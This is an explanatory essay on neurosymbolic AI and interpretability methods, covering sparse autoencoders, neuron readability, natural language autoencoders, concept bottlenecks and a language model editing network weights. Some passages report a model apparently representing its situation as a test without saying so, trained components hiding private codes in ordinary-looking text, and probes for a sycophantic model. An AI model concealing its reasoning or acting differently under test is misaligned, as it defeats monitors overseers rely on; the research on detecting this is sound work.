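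The argument is strong against systems like Cyc, in which people write down what they know about a subject, but weaker against general-purpose tools. Sutton himself recommends "search and learning", and the leading chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a search through a tree of legal moves. The rules of chess and the search procedure are symbolic, but they contain no advice on how to play well. Lean likewise checks proofs without suggesting which theorem to prove next. The Concept Learner falls in between, because its programmers chose operations that suited CLEVR. It has a large advantage on CLEVR but none on photographs, which is roughly what Sutton would predict.

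Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn. Browning and LeCun explain in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that training needs smooth functions, where a small change in a weight has a small effect on the output. A module that manipulates discrete symbols is not smooth, so errors cannot pass back through it.

DeepProbLog shows that this is not always an obstacle, because the probability of an answer can change smoothly even when the answer is discrete. The Concept Learner avoids it by rewarding programs that work. Designers can also attach a calculator to a language model that is already trained. The incompatibility LeCun describes is therefore better understood as a difficulty in training some kinds of hybrid.

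Browning and LeCun's main objection concerns the origin of symbols, which they see as cultural inventions, like words and maps, that people learn to use through a general learning ability. On their account, a machine could do the same, and a hand-built symbol module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck and prevent networks from finding better solutions than their programmers could. They say Marcus holds the opposite view, that a system without symbol manipulation at the start will never acquire it.

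Browning and LeCun wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model and image generators often gave one object's colour to another, such as making a beagle pink when the prompt described a beagle in a pink harness. Later evidence has mostly supported their view that networks can learn to manipulate symbols. The role-and-filler codes that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS came from training, and Li and Webb's networks learned variable binding from varied data. But these codes are approximate, so they do not show that a network can complete a very long proof without outside help.

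Marcus presents Claude Code as a vindication of the position he took in a 2019 debate with the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. They disagreed more about how to give machines abstract reasoning than about whether machines need it. Marcus wanted explicit symbol manipulation alongside networks, while Bengio wanted networks to learn their own high-level variables. Claude Code is weak evidence on this question because its if-then rules show only that engineers find conventional code useful around a language model, not what kind of reasoning the model has learned.

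Kaelbling thinks that arguing about which side is right distracts from the work. "I'm a magpie", she told Scientific American, meaning she will use anything that improves her robots. She thinks symbols are worth adding when they help a system apply knowledge to new situations, but not where the rules have too many exceptions. Browning and LeCun also agree that people should use what works, and they do not want to stop research on hybrids. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it leaves open why a particular combination works and whether it will keep helping as networks improve.

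### Three test cases

Under most of these views, it is clear whether a simple example counts as neurosymbolic. The table shows how the views apply to a language model that uses a calculator, a chess engine that combines a network with search, and a coding agent.

| View | Calculator call | Chess engine | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: symbolic code does an important part of the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
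| Chiatti and colleagues: learning combined with explicit reasoning or knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps including the code around the model |
| D'Avila Garcez: translation between networks and symbols | A hybrid without the full cycle | A hybrid without the full cycle | A hybrid, because it writes and runs programs |
| Browning and LeCun: a hand-built symbol module in the model | Arguably not, since the calculator is outside | Yes, if the search counts as part of the model | A question of "semantics" |

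All three systems are neurosymbolic under the broad definitions, so those definitions can't be used to choose between them. Yet their symbolic parts do very different jobs. Without the calculator, the language model would make more mistakes in long multiplications, but it would still select which numbers to multiply. Without the search, the chess engine would have to play the network's first choice of move without looking ahead. Removing the compiler and tests from a coding agent would prevent it from checking whether its code works, while removing the code that formats its messages would only make them harder to read.

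This kind of comparison can also test the claim that progress in AI will come from hybrid systems. If almost any useful software counts as the symbolic part, nearly every successful AI product will seem to confirm that claim. It is informative only if its proponents name a symbolic component and predict how much worse the system would be without it.

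## What each kind of representation offers for interpretability

Another common argument for symbolic components is that people can read them. Rules and programs look transparent, while a vector is only a list of numbers. But "interpretable" covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. A student's written solution to an equation usually has these three:

- A person can follow it, which means understanding what each line does and why it is there.
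- A machine can check it line by line, without knowing what it is for.
- Edits have predictable effects. If we change a 3 to a 5 in the first line, we can work out beforehand how the answer will change.

People can predict how adjusting a control will affect a system without being able to follow the system's internal workings. They may also find an explanation easy to follow even though no machine can check it.

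### Why one unit rarely has one meaning

The simplest way to make a network readable would be to work out what each unit represents. This worked for some units in early image networks, but others seemed to represent several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*.

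Distributed codes make polysemantic units likely. A network that stores a ball's brightness and size as two mixtures of them loses no information, but neither unit then stands for brightness or for size. *Superposition*, which means storing more features than a vector has dimensions, makes some sharing unavoidable. With two units and three features, for example, a network can point the features in directions 120 degrees apart:

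A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products with A, B, C | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
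| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature active alone comes through perfectly, two active together each come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, they interfere in about 1% of the cases where any feature is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time.

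Looking at one unit at a time would be misleading here, because the first unit has the value −0.5 for both B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. The features correspond to directions, and only one of the three lines up with a unit.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations of the first. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The SAE approximates each activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of its directions d₁ to dₘ:

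x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The weights *z* are never negative, and training minimises the average of

(distance between x and its approximation)² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second part penalises the use of many directions at once, so most of the weights end up at zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary has many more directions than the vectors have dimensions. For one small language model with 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions.

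Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this formula does not require the directions to mean anything to a person. A person or a language model labels each direction afterwards, based on the passages in which it is most active. One label might be "Texas". A program can test the label by using it to predict where else the direction will be active, but a label can pass this test even if it describes something that only tends to accompany the real feature.

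The penalty can also lead training to learn the wrong directions. In the example with three features, A and B together give (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. Representing it with the true directions takes a weight of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2λ. With a single dictionary entry that points along (0.5, 0.87), the penalty is only λ. If A and B often occur together, training can therefore produce one entry for the combination, which reconstructs the vector perfectly but does not show that it has two parts.

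Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right directions by building artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, largely the most common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features.

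They then trained SAEs on real language models but kept some parts at or near their random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for precise edits, against 0.72. The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because one version only had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, so each could still have a component of up to 0.6 in a direction learned in training. But the tests clearly can't distinguish a dictionary of real features from one that is largely the result of random starting values. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also cites a finding that two SAEs that differ only in their random start share only about 30% of their features.

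The best evidence for SAEs and related tools comes from editing a model's features and checking how its output changes. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They then replaced that feature with one for California, and it answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard for an explanation, because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted the wrong answer. They also point out that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, and that each analysis takes a lot of human work.

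Edits are less predictable across many inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the effect of steering a model can vary with the input and sometimes go against the intended direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looks for statistics that would identify unreliable features before anyone edits them. Selecting features better also helps. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled posts from online forums to select and name features, which then steered a model towards a topic almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that needs relatively little compute. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better. McCoy and colleagues' edits to role-filler codes succeeded about nine times in ten, but the researchers knew the structure of the tasks in advance.

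### Are single neurons readable after all?

SAEs are worth using only if a network's own units are too hard to interpret directly. Two articles from the interpretability company Goodfire dispute that the units are this hard to interpret. Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network used in much of the early work, were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same, 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret.

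Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many of the apparently unrelated functions developed from an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation.

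Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another Qwen model.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | Prediction loss rises by 2.9% |
| Tell from a neuron's description whether a passage will activate it | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description | 73% of the repairable damage undone |

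Telling a relevant passage from random text is fairly easy, so the 95% is the least impressive of these figures. The simulation is a better test because it measures how much of a neuron's effect the description captures. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results apply to models with secret designs.

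Even if these results hold up, superposition would remain in the residual stream. A transformer layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If each neuron has its own meaning and adds its own vector to the stream, those vectors must overlap. A network could therefore compute with something close to a local code in its neurons and pass the results on in a distributed code, and a researcher might need different tools to study the neurons and the residual stream.

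### Translating activations into text

The largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team once sought a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now focuses on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving practical. The work is also more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

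Some of the new tools produce only words or short phrases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies one fixed linear map per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) produce several lines of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

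1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector.
3. Training adjusts both to bring the two vectors closer together.

The design resembles an SAE with English in place of the dictionary. According to Šekrst and Geld, the NLAs for three Claude models recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

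These descriptions can reveal things that a model's answers do not. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model apparently represented its situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. In another case, the descriptions suggested that early versions of the model represented an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

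Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the benefit on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. It almost always did better when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it could not report when asked. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was far more accurate from the text alone, so these tests would show less benefit for that model.

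An NLA's weakness is that training rewards descriptions for helping the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released NLA by replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter, but it suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist, so a description could get a name or date wrong and still score well.

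Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data where the truth was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false phrase carried information that only the reconstructor trained with that verbaliser could use. The phrase read as ordinary English, but its effect did not depend on its meaning. An independently trained reconstructor mostly ignored these codes but still relied on the true claims, which gives researchers a way to detect the codes.

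Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that as training goes on, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), general themes are safer to trust than specific claims, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are safer than those that appear once. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by using a language model to reward true statements near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

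NLAs are thus the easiest of these tools to follow, but among the hardest to check. When Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", researchers changed the NLA's description to say "mouse", turned both descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

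### Checked symbols that people cannot follow

By contrast, a machine can check a formal proof even when people struggle to understand it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a 166-page manuscript and Lean code that lets a machine check every step of the formal proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the result but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said it "doesn't teach us much" as written, though it could help the field after serious rewriting.

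He complained that the manuscript does not indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea feeds into another. A proof can be valid without this information, and Lean treats a step containing the central idea the same way as routine algebra. A reader could verify all 166 pages and still not know what to try on a similar problem. Tristan Buckmaster said his own rushed paper on the subject was not well written either, but its introduction at least had all the key ideas.

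Part of the difficulty comes from how the proof is written rather than from its use of symbols. NPR also conducted its interviews only two weeks after the announcement, and mathematicians may eventually produce a clear version. That version would add something the checked proof lacked, so a proof can be checked without being understood.

Large collections of rules are hard to follow for a different reason. Each of the 25 million statements in Cyc may be clear, but someone who read one per second for eight hours a day would need well over two years to get through them. By the end, they would still not know how the statements interact. Suppose a bank's program applies the first rule that fits:

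1. If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse the loan.
2. If the applicant owns a house, approve the loan.

Swapping the two rules changes the outcome for every homeowner who has missed a payment, even though their text stays the same. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions produce over a million combinations, and Claude Code's leaked component has 486 branching points. A computer can calculate the effect of an edit exactly by running the program on any case we specify, which is an advantage over a network. But a person can't necessarily predict that effect by reading the rules. The programs that AlexNot writes for grid puzzles are easy to follow mainly because they are short.

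Labels can also mislead. If a programmer replaced the word "pedestrian" with "X17" throughout a set of rules, the program would make the same decisions. The readable name helps only if pedestrians are what activate the symbol. In a driving system with a reasoning shortcut, red lights may activate "pedestrian" as well, and the rules that use the word would look just as sensible. Readers can therefore see from symbolic rules how a conclusion follows from the inputs to the rules, but not what those inputs mean.

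### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to combine learned perception with readable symbols. One network turns an image into scores for a fixed list of human-named concepts, and a second part, often much simpler, computes the answer from those scores alone. Training requires images labeled with both the concepts and the answers.

Suppose a model grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee with this formula:

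severity = 3 × (bone spurs) + 2 × (narrowed joint)

For one patient, the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.1 and a narrowed joint 0.9, so the severity is 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. A doctor sees clear bone spurs on the X-ray and changes their score to 1, which raises the severity to 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. The doctor did not need to know anything about the network's weights to make this correction, and could have calculated its effect beforehand.

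The main benefit of the design is that people can correct a concept. The step from concepts to answer is easy to follow, a machine can recompute it, and edits to it have exact effects. The step from image to concepts is still an ordinary network, but people can compare its concept scores with what they see in the image.

However, the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose a model must tell crows from blackbirds, and "black feathers" is the only concept on its list. Both birds have black feathers, so the concept should not help. But scores range from 0 to 1, and the network can give crows 0.95 and blackbirds 0.85. Both scores count as a correct "yes" for black feathers, but the second part of the model can use the difference to answer "crow" for any score above 0.9.

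Someone looking at the scores would conclude that the model recognised crows by their black feathers. If that person saw a blackbird with a score of 0.85 and corrected the score to 1, the answer would change from "blackbird" to "crow". Leakage therefore makes the explanation false, and it also means that correcting a concept can make the answer wrong instead of improving it. The private codes that Dingeto found in NLAs are a similar problem, except that the information is hidden in the choice of words instead of in decimal places.

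Designers can reduce leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1, or by training the second part on the labels that people supplied, so that it never learns to use the decimals. With either change, the model cannot tell the two birds apart until somebody adds another concept, such as size. The drop in accuracy shows how much of the model's success did not come from the listed concepts. Rounding does not remove all leakage, since a network trained end to end could still learn to pass extra information by giving a wrong value to a concept that rarely matters.

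### Language models that read and edit weights

SAEs, NLAs and concept bottlenecks all give people a more readable substitute for a network's own numbers. In November 2026, four researchers at MIT tested whether a language model could work with those numbers directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of other networks and asked it to say what those networks did, repair them or write new ones, all without using ordinary training. They released complete logs, which Maier (2026) used in *Weight-Space Programming* to sort the results by strength. He considers the first three rows of the table solid measurements and the rest weaker.

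| Task | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the mathematics of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% | One run for each computing budget; no comparison with simpler fixes |
| Repair a network that drives a car over a ramp | From no successes in 256 attempts to 1,024 out of 1,024 | One task and one edit |
| Write networks for three simple games | Far better than a trained network in one game, slightly worse in another, about 60% of its score in the third | No comparison with the same strategies as ordinary code |
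| Name the game or shape that a network had learned | 4 out of 4 games, 3 out of 3 shapes | Few cases, with revealing inputs |
| Name the language of a small text model | 6 out of 6 attempts | Stated confidence of only 48–62% among three options |
| Pick out a sycophantic model, one trained to flatter users | 0 out of 4 from weights alone | 3 out of 3 after the task became easier |

In the first task, Astra could run code and try the small model on practice problems. It found that the model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, and traced the loops to one direction in the activations. It then removed that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows that the edited weights all lie in two layers.

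The edit removed an obstacle and did not teach the model mathematics. Takehi and colleagues checked this by trying the same task on a model that rarely loops, and its score barely changed (from 6.8% to at most 7.7%). The result is good evidence about interpretability because the diagnosis implied which model an edit should and should not help. However, a second run might have gone differently. With half as many practice attempts, the mathematics score reached only 14.1%.

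Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have done the same as Astra. Astra used a known method, in which it wrote four pairs of texts, measured which weights contributed to looping and then cut them back. This is a fair objection to the claim that the ability is superhuman. It matters less for interpretability, because the cost of expert labour is a large part of the problem, so a model that reliably applied known methods would already be useful.

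The networks that Astra wrote from scratch are a special case. For Breakout, in which a paddle has to hit a ball, Astra first designed a procedure that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then converted it into weights. The resulting network effectively has built-in symbols, and a person can follow it because the program came before the weights. This does not show that Astra can find such a program in trained weights.

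The reading tests were meant to show this, but they were quite easy. The game networks had 10 × 10 grids as inputs, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". In the Breakout network, the largest weights for the agent lie along the bottom row, which suggests a paddle. Goedecke made the patterns visible with a few lines of code. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for three of the games from a much smaller model, which took about an hour for each. Astra did better on one question with a definite answer, identifying exactly which attention heads in the small text models copy earlier text, although it used a method human researchers had already published.

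The sycophancy test is closest to what a safety auditor would need, because the inputs contained no clues to the answer. Astra failed every time when it had only the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it identified the correct model all three times, but guessing between two models would produce that result one time in eight.
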